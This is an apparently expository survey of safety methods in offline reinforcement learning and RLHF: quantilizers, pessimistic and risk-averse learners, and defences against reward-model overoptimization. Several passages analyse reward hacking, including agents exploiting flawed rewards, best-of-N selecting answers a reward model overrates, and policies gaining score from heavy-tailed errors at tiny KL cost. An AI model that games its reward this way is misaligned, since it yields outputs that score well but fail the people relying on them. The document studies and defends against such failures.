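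Hidden gains weaken the guarantee because they can cancel hidden losses in the average. If half of people's actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and half have a hidden loss of 1,000, the average is zero, but the top tenth might contain only harmful actions. When hidden gains can be as large as c, the guarantee at q = 0.1 drops by a further 9c. When they have no limit, Carey proves that only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

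Carey also proves that the worst case has no limit if a policy takes an action that the base distribution never takes. With continuous actions, this applies to any method that outputs a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of imitation and estimated value. TD3+BC, published two years later, has this form.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks with flawed rewards: driving a car up a hill, hopping and video pinball. Quantilizers beat a reward-maximizing agent on all three, because that agent exploited the flaws each time. But they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the networks only approximate the distribution the theorem describes.

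In long tasks, total harm still grows at most C-fold if the harm from each decision adds up and the policy faces the same situations as before. But if harm comes from a combination of two decisions, such as giving two drugs that are dangerous only together, a cap of C on each decision allows a C²-fold increase. A KL penalty doesn't impose even the single-decision cap, because it limits an average over actions. This matters most when errors in the reward estimate are heavy-tailed. In the earlier drug example, the use of drug C rose from 0.01% to 18% under a penalty with α = 2, an 1,800-fold increase.

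### When the collectors avoided the danger

Pessimism works much better if the people who collected the data knew about A's rare loss and mostly avoided A. Suppose only one of the 250 records uses A, with a reward of 1. The 3/√N margin then gives A a score of −2, so the learner picks B. CQL with α = 0.1 takes A about 1.4% of the time, compared with always on the original data. The data still contain no record of the loss, but both methods now penalize A because it is rare in the data.

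Li, Misra and colleagues, in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), show how strong this effect can be. They trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on datasets in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. ATAC, a pessimistic actor-critic method that trains its critic adversarially, got these scores on four of the robot datasets:

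| Data | Data collector | Cloning | ATAC, true rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, everything recorded while training that policy | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, partly trained and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

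On the first dataset, ATAC did better with wrong rewards than with the right ones. With zero rewards, its hopper stayed upright for almost all of a 1,000-step episode, while the policy that collected the data lasted 457 steps on average.

Li and colleagues explain this with a grid world containing a key and lava. Recorded runs ended early if they touched the lava but could continue indefinitely if they reached the key. PEVI, the pessimistic method from Jin and colleagues' proof, assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a record, so it favors behavior that can stay within the data for a long time. It therefore reaches the key under all three wrong rewards, while cloning fails. Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data.

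Whether this produces good behavior depends on the data. Hopper and walker runs end when the robot falls, so longer runs are generally better. Cheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, and the cheetah trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than cloning. More varied data also weakened the effect, as in the second row of the table, because an agent can stay within such data in more ways, including bad ones.

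Some details of the experiments make the results less striking. For each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues chose among up to four settings by running the policies and comparing their true scores, so the true reward still had some influence. Less pessimistic methods were also less reliable. On the walker data from a partly trained policy, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zeros. This drop doesn't show that CQL needs correct rewards, because the researchers had also deleted the falls from the wrong-reward datasets, and CQL scored only 2.1 with true rewards when the falls were deleted.

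They deleted the falls because a recorded fall is part of the data, so a learner whose only objective is to stay within the data could meet it by falling over and staying on the ground.

The same idea did fairly well on a safety benchmark. Li and colleagues removed every step that incurred a safety cost from 16 datasets, then ran ATAC and PSPI, a version of Bellman-consistent pessimism, without giving either any safety information. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialized method for each dataset, which had the full data and a cost target, stayed within the limit on 7. But on the four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were about 3 to 6 times the limit. These costs are also averages, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

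The corresponding theorem requires that the data distribution cover only safe states and that some safe policy be able to stay within it. Action A doesn't meet the first condition. The 200 records happen not to include the loss, but the process that generated them produces it once in every 500 uses of A.

Deleting recorded losses would make matters worse for a random hazard like this. A robot's fall usually results from its earlier movements, so a policy can learn to avoid those movements, but A's loss has no warning signs. Deleting the losses from A's records would raise the share of datasets in which A looks perfectly safe from 67% to 100%.

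## Offline methods that target the worst outcomes

A learner that maximizes average return can accept a danger that is clear in its records. Suppose action A still incurred its large loss once in 500 uses, but lost 100 points instead of 1,000. Its true average would be 0.8, so even a perfectly informed learner would choose it over action B, which always earns 0.5. Someone who couldn't tolerate a 100-point loss would choose B. Risk-averse methods build this preference into the objective, and a few offline methods combine it with pessimism.

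### Averaging the worst tenth

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) at level q is the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes. At level 0.1, the worst tenth of the milder A's outcomes consists of the 0.2% that are losses and another 9.8% that earn 1 point:

(0.002 × −100 + 0.098 × 1) / 0.1 = −1.02

This is below B's 0.5, so a learner that maximizes CVaR picks B. For the original A, which loses 1,000, CVaR is −19 at level 0.1 and −199 at level 0.01.

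A single Q-value isn't enough to compute this. The learner needs the lower part of the distribution of returns, which it can describe by quantiles. If Z(s, a; τ) is the return that a fraction τ of outcomes fall at or below, then

CVaR_q(s, a) = (1/q) × the integral of Z(s, a; τ) over τ from 0 to q

A **distributional critic** is a network that takes s, a and τ as inputs and outputs this quantile. It bootstraps like an ordinary critic, with the error δ = r + γ Z(s′, a′; τ′) − Z(s, a; τ), but minimizes

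|τ − 1(δ < 0)| × H(δ)

where H is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. When τ is 0.1, an estimate that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles roughly where a tenth of the targets lie below it.

CVaR is also the lowest average that an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/q. At level 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of A's loss of 1,000 from 0.2% to 2%, which again gives a CVaR of −19. But if A's 200 records contain no such loss, its estimated probability is zero and multiplying it by ten has no effect, so A's estimated CVaR stays at 1.

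### Imitation with a risk-averse critic

Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the offline risk-averse actor-critic (ORAAC). It keeps BCQ's policy design and replaces the critic with a distributional one:

π(s) = b + λ ξ(s, b), with b drawn from a model of the recorded actions

The network ξ adjusts the imitated action b to raise CVaR, and λ limits the size of the adjustment.

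They first tested the critic without the offline restriction, on a simulated car that had to reach a goal quickly. Above a speed limit, each step had a 20% chance of losing 25 points. A risk-neutral agent drove at full power and had an average return of 79.8, with a CVaR of 15.6 at level 0.1. The risk-averse agent stayed below the limit, and its average return and CVaR were both 48.0. A third agent also tried to maximize CVaR but assumed that returns follow a normal distribution. It underestimated their spread and drove as fast as the risk-neutral agent.

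For the offline tests, they added random penalties to three D4RL robots. These are the results on data from partly trained policies, with CVaR at level 0.1 first and the average second:

| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | 9 / 344 | −56 / 727 | 674 / 1,068 |
| Imitation only | 10 / 354 | −84 / 425 | 727 / 1,081 |
| Risk-averse critic only | −55 / −52 | 55 / 92 | 71 / 113 |
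| BEAR, which is risk-neutral | 15 / 312 | 517 / 1,318 | 1,252 / 1,575 |
| ORAAC | 214 / 331 | 751 / 1,282 | 1,416 / 1,482 |

ORAAC needs both imitation and risk aversion. Imitation alone reproduces the risks the data collector took, and risk aversion alone fails completely because the critic's quantiles for actions missing from the data are as unreliable as ordinary Q-values. On the cheetah task, a version trained for CVaR at level 0.25 reached a CVaR of 252 at level 0.1, higher than the version trained for level 0.1. Training for a very small tail uses less of the data.

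### A penalty on every quantile

Staying close to the recorded actions is a handicap when many of them are bad. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply the CQL penalty to the quantiles. Their method, CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic), minimizes

α E[ ln Σ exp Z(s, a′; τ) − Z(s, a; τ) ] + the distributional Bellman error

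averaged over random values of τ. In a table, with squared distance between quantiles as the error, each update gives

new Z(s, a; τ) = target Z(s, a; τ) − c(s, a), with c(s, a) = (α/2) [ μ(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

Because the shift c is the same for every τ, the penalty moves the whole distribution up or down without changing its shape. The actor can then maximize either CVaR (CODAC-C) or the average (CODAC-N), which lets researchers separate the effects of pessimism and risk aversion.

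Ma and colleagues did this in Risky PointMass, where a point moves across a square to a goal. A direct route often crosses a circle in which every step has a 10% chance of losing 50 points. The data came from the training of a risk-neutral agent. Violations are steps inside the circle over 100 test episodes:

| Method | Average | Median | CVaR at 0.1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.4 | 93 |
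| CODAC-N | −8.60 | −4.05 | −52.0 | 108 |
| ORAAC | −10.67 | −4.55 | −64.1 | 139 |
| CODAC-C | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.7 | 0 |

CODAC-N and CODAC-C have the same kind of penalty, but only CODAC-C avoids the circle, so pessimism didn't make the other policies risk-averse. ORAAC also targets CVaR but did worst, probably because it imitates data with a lot of poor early behavior.

Crossing the circle gained CQL about 0.7 points in a typical episode but incurred expected penalties of about 4.7 points per episode. A learner with accurate estimates would have avoided the circle even if it optimized only the average. Ma and colleagues suggest that CQL did badly because the average is very sensitive to outliers, which the training data may lack. Part of CODAC-C's advantage may therefore come from correcting an estimation error rather than from optimizing a different objective.

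The methods ranked similarly on a comparable task with a four-legged robot, with 348 violations for CODAC-C, 936 for CODAC-N and 1,854 for CQL. On the cheetah's mixed data, CODAC-C exceeded the speed threshold in 11% of steps, compared with 54% for CODAC-N.

But on data from a partly trained walker, CQL and CODAC-N, which target the average return, reached CVaRs of 1,344 and 1,159, while CODAC-C and ORAAC, which target CVaR, reached 902 and 663. Ma and colleagues suspect that CVaR estimates vary more and make training unstable. CODAC-C computes its estimate from 32 random quantiles, of which only about three fall in the worst tenth. For a loss that occurs once in 500 uses, none of the 32 quantiles would fall in the relevant part of the distribution in 94% of updates, even if the critic had learned that part perfectly.

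### Sampling bad transitions

ORAAC and CODAC use one mechanism against missing data and another against random losses. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use a single mechanism for both. Their method, 1R2R, works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the data.
2. Start from a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, and draw ten possible next states from the ensemble.
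3. Rank them by estimated value and continue from a random one of the worst fraction q.
4. Train an actor-critic algorithm on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

With q at 0.5, the simulator picks among the five worst of the ten. Formally, it chooses weights ξ that

minimize Σ T̄(s′) ξ(s′) V(s′), with 0 ≤ ξ(s′) ≤ 1/q and Σ T̄(s′) ξ(s′) = 1

where T̄(s′) is the ensemble's overall probability of reaching state s′. The ten candidates can differ because the models disagree or because each model predicts a random outcome. If both kinds of variation follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_E for disagreement and σ_A for randomness, and value changes by K per unit of state, the next state's CVaR is

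V(average next state) − k_q |K| √( σ_E² + σ_A² )

The multiplier k_q is 0.8 when q is 0.5 and 1.75 when q is 0.1.

1R2R penalizes the two blood-pressure drugs from the MOPO example almost equally. For the familiar drug, the models agreed on an average and each predicted a standard deviation of 15. For the unfamiliar one, each predicted a standard deviation of only 2, but their averages varied with a standard deviation of 15. With K = 1 and q = 0.5, 1R2R's penalties are 12.0 and 12.1, whereas MOPO penalized mainly the familiar drug and MOReL only the unfamiliar one. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the two kinds of uncertainty separately might work better if one is poorly estimated.

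"One Risk to Rule Them All" tests 1R2R on a currency exchange task, in which an agent must convert 100 units before a deadline while the rate moves randomly. Waiting for a better rate earns more on average but sometimes forces the agent to convert at a worse one.

| Method | Average | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 100.4 | 27.0 |
| 1R2R without the bad transitions | 99.7 | 31.4 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 |
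| CQL | 89.4 | 41.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 |

Here the methods with the best averages have some of the worst tails. Removing the bad transitions halved 1R2R's CVaR, while replacing the ensemble with one model barely changed it. Most of the protection therefore came from aversion to random outcomes rather than caution about missing data.

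This distinction had less support in other tasks. In a simulation of HIV treatment with drugs of varying effectiveness, 1R2R had a CVaR of 53.9 and RAMBO 52.5, although RAMBO maximizes the average in its adversarial simulator. CODAC had 26.7. On twelve datasets of robots walking or hopping against random forces, CQL had a better CVaR than 1R2R on six, once by only 0.1, and TD3+BC beat 1R2R on four. The gap was widest for a walker with strong forces and a mixture of expert and partly trained data, where 1R2R scored 10.8, CQL 55.5 and TD3+BC 60.2. Rigter and colleagues attribute such results to model-based methods' difficulty with mixed data.

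1R2R also doesn't directly optimize the CVaR that these tests used to score it. It applies risk aversion at every step (**dynamic risk**), while the tests measure the worst tenth of whole episodes (**static risk**). Over ten steps at q = 0.5, the adversary can make a sequence of bad transitions up to 1,024 times as likely, so Rigter and colleagues use mild levels between 0.5 and 0.9. They concede that dynamic risk is hard to interpret and can be too conservative.

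*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) returns to static risk with spectral measures, which average the quantiles and give the worst outcomes the most weight. CVaR is one example. According to the paper, only a few earlier methods address offline risk aversion, and errors in a learned simulator can compound over many steps.

### How rare the losses were

Urpí and colleagues meant their penalty on the cheetah's speed to represent a rare catastrophe, the robot breaking. But wherever the tests of these three methods used a separate penalty, it was common in risky situations:

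| Test | Loss | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 25 | 20% of steps above the speed limit |
| Cheetah | 70 | 10% of steps above a speed threshold |
| Walker and hopper | 30 and 50 | 10% of steps at a steep angle |
| Risky PointMass | 50 | 10% of steps in the circle |
| Four-legged robot | 50 or 90 | 10% or 5% of steps in the risky region |
| Currency, HIV and noisy walking | No separate penalty | Random variation throughout |

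The paper on CODAC gives two conflicting settings for the four-legged robot, so the table includes both.

With a 10% chance per step, 44 risky steps give a 99% chance that the data contain at least one penalty. Action A, with its 1 in 500 chance, needs 2,301 uses to reach the same probability. Urpí and colleagues also report that most of their recorded data lie in the risky region. If half of a million steps were risky, the dataset would contain about 50,000 penalties.

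Risky PointMass comes closest to having too few losses in its data. The agent that supplied the data spent 94 steps in the circle over 100 test episodes, which implies about nine penalties. The agent's 100 training episodes probably contained more, because it was still learning to reach the goal.

The evaluations could also miss a very rare disaster. In the noisy walking tests, Rigter and colleagues computed CVaR from the worst two of every 20 episodes. If a policy failed once in 500 episodes, 96% of these batches would contain no failure.

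### CODAC's lower bound

Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CODAC's estimate of every quantile is no higher than the true quantile. Since CVaR is an average of quantiles, its estimate is also low enough. The proof requires records of every action in each recorded state and an α large enough to outweigh the margin

Δ(s, a) = (1/ζ) √( 5|S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / n(s, a) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n(s, a) is the number of records, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The critical quantity is ζ. The proof assumes that the probability density of returns is at least ζ everywhere in the possible range, so the distribution can't have gaps.

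Action A violates this assumption because it can return 1 or −1,000 but nothing in between, which makes ζ zero and the margin infinite. If A's rare losses were instead spread evenly over a range of 1,000 points, the density there would be 0.002/1,000, so 1/ζ would be 500,000. With one state, two actions, 200 records and δ at 0.05, the margin would be about 178,000 points, although the returns span only about 1,000. Nobody could tell from a clean dataset that α needs to be so large. In the risk-sensitive robot tests, Ma and colleagues instead found that weaker penalties worked best on most datasets.

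With an ordinary α, the shift raises A relative to B, as CQL's penalty did. On the clean records, with α at 1 and μ proportional to the exponential of the recorded average, every quantile of A rises from 1 to 1.11, and every quantile of B falls from 0.5 to 0.06. A therefore has the higher CVaR at every level.

### What smaller tails cost

Later theory gives guarantees without requiring a minimum density. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) study problems with a single decision. For each policy, they estimate F_π, the cumulative distribution of outcomes, by reweighting the records. Their rule then chooses the policy that maximizes

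ρ(F̂_π) − L R(π)

where ρ is the risk measure, F̂_π is the estimated distribution and R(π) bounds the largest error in any of its cumulative probabilities. The constant L converts an error in probability into an error in ρ. If all the bounds hold, the chosen policy falls short of the best one, π⋆, by at most

2 L R(π⋆)

As with pessimism about averages, only the best policy needs good coverage, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Wan and colleagues therefore conclude that risk aversion has no additional statistical cost. This is true of the rate, but L also matters. If outcomes span a range D, L is D for the average and D/q for CVaR. They derive the second constant for the upper tail, but it applies equally to the lower one. For a range of 1,001:

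| Objective | L | Records needed, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,001 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 10,010 | 100 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 100,100 | 10,000 |
| CVaR at 0.001 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

These requirements may be too strict. Among n records, about nq come from the worst fraction q, so the error in their average should shrink roughly as D/√(nq). At that rate, CVaR at level 0.1 would need 10 times as many records as the overall average, rather than 100 times as many.

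The rule still picks A in the running example. With 250 records and 95% confidence, the paper's bound on the error in probability is 0.91 for always choosing A and 2.4 for always choosing B, even though this error can't exceed 1. B gets the larger penalty because it has fewer records.

The method adds an unseen tail only when a group of patients never received a treatment. It then assigns those patients the worst possible outcome under that treatment. If they make up 10% of all patients, the treatment's estimated CVaR at level 0.1 equals that worst outcome. This protects against actions missing from the data, but not against a hidden tail in an action with 200 clean records. The method also requires the exact probability with which the behavior policy chose each action. A website can log these probabilities, but hospitals don't know them.

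CVaR can also be written as a maximization over a threshold b, where X is the return:

CVaR_q = max over b of { b − (1/q) E[ max(b − X, 0) ] }

For A at level 0.1, the best b is 1, which gives 1 − 10 × 0.002 × 1,001, or about −19, as before. More generally, an **optimized certainty equivalent** is the maximum over b of b + E[u(X − b)], where the function u weights shortfalls more heavily than gains. In a task with many decisions, a learner can fix b, add the return so far to the state, and maximize an ordinary average. The earlier theory of pessimism then applies, but at level 0.1 the factor 1/q widens a range of 1,001 to one of 10,010, and the margins grow with it.

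**Entropic risk** is another member of this family:

−(1/k) ln E[ e^(−kX) ]

A larger k means more aversion to risk. When k is 0.01, A's true entropic risk is −381, but the estimate from 200 clean records is again 1. The constant L is now (e^(kD) − 1)/k, which grows exponentially with the range. For a range of 1,001, L is about 2.2 million, so the bound requires about 5 million times as many records as it does for the average.

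Entropic risk suits sequences of decisions because a learner can apply it recursively:

V(s) = max over a of −(1/k) ln E[ e^(−k(r + V(s′))) ]

Without discounting, this gives the same result as applying it once to the total return, so static and dynamic risk no longer conflict. Wan and colleagues credit Zhang and others (2024) with the first provably efficient method for risk-aware offline reinforcement learning, which covers only this measure. However, D is the range of the total return, so it is 120 for 120 decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. With k at 0.1, e^(kD) is then about 163,000.

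### Heavy-tailed rewards

All the values of L above assume a known range. Wan and colleagues' bounds on cumulative probabilities also hold for unbounded rewards, but an arbitrarily small error in probability can then change the average or CVaR by any amount. They leave this case to future work.

Rewards are **heavy-tailed** when extreme values become less likely only slowly as they grow. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−κ), for x of at least 1. A smaller κ means a heavier tail, and the variance is infinite when κ is 2 or less. With 200 records, the largest loss is typically around 200^(1/κ):

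| κ | True average loss | Typical largest recorded loss | Share of the average due to larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 34 | 17% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 124 | 62% |

The missing share shrinks slowly as records are added. Halving it takes 8 times as many records when κ is 1.5 and 2,048 times as many when κ is 1.1.

Some estimators for such data are less sensitive to extreme values than the plain average. The median of means, for example, splits the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. The median can hide the loss that matters here. Suppose A's 200 records include one loss of 1,000. If the records are split into ten groups of 20, nine groups average 1 and the other averages −49, so the median is 1. The plain average is −4.0, which would correctly rule A out.

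The median of means has a valid margin of error, but the user must supply an upper limit on the variance and can't infer one from clean records of A.

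## Pessimism about learned reward models

Developers of language models also have to optimize an estimate that they can't fully trust. People can judge only a small sample of a model's responses, so developers train a second network to predict those judgments. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic process in three steps:

1. Train a language model to follow users' requests.
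2. Ask people which of two responses they prefer, and fit a **reward model** to their answers.
3. Sample new responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring ones.

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r̂(x, y). Its training usually assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) ]))

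so a response that leads by one point should win 73% of comparisons.

**Best-of-N sampling** skips the third step. It draws N responses from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Developers who do train the language model usually add a **KL penalty**, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from a **reference model**, typically the language model before this training. Each part has a counterpart in offline reinforcement learning:

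| Language models | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response | State and action |
| Reward model's score | Estimated Q-value |
| Reference model | Behavior policy |
| Best-of-N with a large N | Choosing the highest estimate |
| KL penalty | Behavior constraint |

The whole response counts as one action, so there is no bootstrapping to multiply the errors. The language model can also produce new responses at any time, but only the reward model scores them, so they don't correct its mistakes.

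### More samples, worse answers

Suppose the reference model answers a math problem correctly 20% of the time. Another 79.9% of its answers are ordinary wrong ones, and the last 0.1% are wrong answers in a style that the reward model overrates. The scores are 1 for correct answers, 0 for ordinary wrong ones and 2 for the overrated ones, whose true reward is 0. Best-of-N then gives these results:

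| N | Correct | Overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 1% |
| 25 | 97% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

More samples help at first because a correct answer is more likely to be among them. With enough samples, an answer that the reward model overrates is also likely to appear, and it is selected because it has the highest score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this trade-off. They measure the reward model's quality by ε², its average squared error on the reference model's responses, which is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 here. They measure coverage by the *average* ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference model's:

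C_avg(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

This is 5 for a policy that always answers correctly and 1,000 for one that always gives the overrated answer. Up to a constant, best-of-N falls short of a policy π by at most

R_max C_avg(π) ln(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks with N and the second grows. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable part is on the order of ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring coverage and constants. Best-of-N does match the better rate when the *largest* probability ratio is also small, as it is for the policy that always answers correctly.

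### Pessimism at selection time

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximizes

E_π[ r̂(x, y) ] − (β/2) [ C_avg(π) − 1 ]

The bracket is the χ² divergence, as in the analysis of conservative Q-learning. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that a policy's average reward error is at most √(C_avg(π) ε²), which is never more than (β/2) C_avg(π) + ε²/(2β). Subtracting the penalty therefore cancels the part of the error that grows as the policy leaves the data. The remaining error is at most β/2 + ε²/(2β), or 0.11 in the example if β is 0.2. The KL divergence can't cancel this part because, as in the earlier drug example, it is far smaller than the χ² divergence for a policy that favors rare actions.

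The best policy under the χ² penalty has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max{ 0, [ r̂(x, y) − λ ] / β }

The algorithm samples from it without any training:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes the average of the weights max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} equal to 1.
3. Go through a set of N responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
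4. If it accepts none, return one more draw from the reference model.

With β at 0.2, this policy answers correctly 99% of the time and gives the overrated answer 1% of the time. More samples don't change these proportions. The best possible KL penalty would give 78% correct answers, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. The χ² weights grow only in proportion to the score, so no response becomes more than 10 times as likely in this example. The χ² penalty therefore also caps probability ratios, as quantilizers do.

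Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times √(C_avg(π) ε²), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Choosing that β requires knowing the coverage and the reward model's error, so in practice the user has to tune it.

They tested the method on math and chemistry questions, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models and three benchmarks. With 8,192 samples, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, although many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. The comparison favors pessimism somewhat, since the researchers used the best β for each case but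 fixed N at a level where best-of-N tends to fail. They suspect the gaps were small because answers were either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal.

### A reward model that expects to be exploited

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the scores instead of the selection rule. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model to minimize

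[ average score of the best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses ] + β × prediction loss

The current reward model ranks the best-of-n responses highest, so training lowers the scores of the responses an optimizer is most likely to choose. The prediction loss, which measures how badly the scores fit people's recorded choices, keeps those scores from falling arbitrarily. Xu and colleagues set β, the weight on this loss, to 10, so lowering the gap by one point is worthwhile only if the loss rises by less than 0.1. Bellman-consistent pessimism also looks for a low value that still fits the data.

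They prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, provided that the comparisons cover the other policy's responses. They then trained a language model with one billion parameters to summarize online posts. Another language model judged how often its summaries beat human ones:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
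|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Optimizing the ordinary reward model without a KL penalty ruined the summaries. The pessimistic reward model didn't need the penalty, and its best policy was far from the reference model, so distance alone is a poor sign that a policy has gone wrong. However, that policy was only slightly better than the best one trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The advantage was larger on a task of completing film reviews positively, where PET scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0.

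### Subtracting a caution score

Lowering the score of each unfamiliar response is closer to the lower confidence bounds of offline reinforcement learning. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, select the response with the highest value of

r̂(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the reward model's representation of the response at one of its layers. P is a smaller network trained to predict T on typical responses. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual responses, so the squared error is used to measure how unfamiliar a response is.

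They trained P on a small language model's answers to GSM8K problems, without using any labels of which answers were correct. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder math problems of MATH-500, and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
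| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Caution score alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Combining the reward model with the caution score worked best on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model made results worse than using the caution score alone, even though the caution score only favors the most typical response and doesn't estimate whether an answer is right. Some of the caution score's benefit may come from favoring answers in the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without that format first out of 1,000, and the caution score moved it down to 996th.

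A more accurate P didn't help. Larger versions predicted T with about half the error of the smaller ones but gave slightly lower accuracy with many samples. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger versions also predicted T well on unfamiliar responses, so prediction error no longer identified those responses. Replacing T with the output of a random network worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% accuracy with 512 samples.

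### Scores with a distribution

A reward model could instead output a whole distribution of plausible rewards, for example from an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single score from it by imagining an adversary. The adversary replaces the distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them:

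r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q, p) } = −β ln E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

The result is the entropic risk from the previous section, with k = 1/β. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², it equals m − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1:

| β | Exact adjusted score | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.4 | 1.4 |
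| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.2 |
| Close to 0 | −1 | No lower limit |

The exact formula gives a value between the average score and the lowest score, and both extremes are common ways of combining reward models. The approximation can give a value below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

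The paper is purely theoretical, and its formula depends on a good starting distribution. It also shows that a standard Bayesian argument gives β ln E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the scores of uncertain responses. The pessimism therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty alone.

### Enormous errors at almost no KL cost

The example with the overrated answer had a maximum score of 2. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors have no upper limit. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and study the case where X is heavy-tailed.

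Suppose the reference model produces a response with an error above t with probability q = t^(−3). A new policy raises this probability to α = 10/t and otherwise behaves in the same way. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, since it gets at least t extra points in a fraction 10/t of cases. The KL divergence is

α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln[ (1 − α)/(1 − q) ]

| t | q | α | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
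|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 | 100 billion |

The policy can thus gain 10 points with almost no KL divergence. Nearly all of its responses stay the same, so users get no benefit. With a light tail such as q = e^(−t), the same gain at t = 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 9.9.

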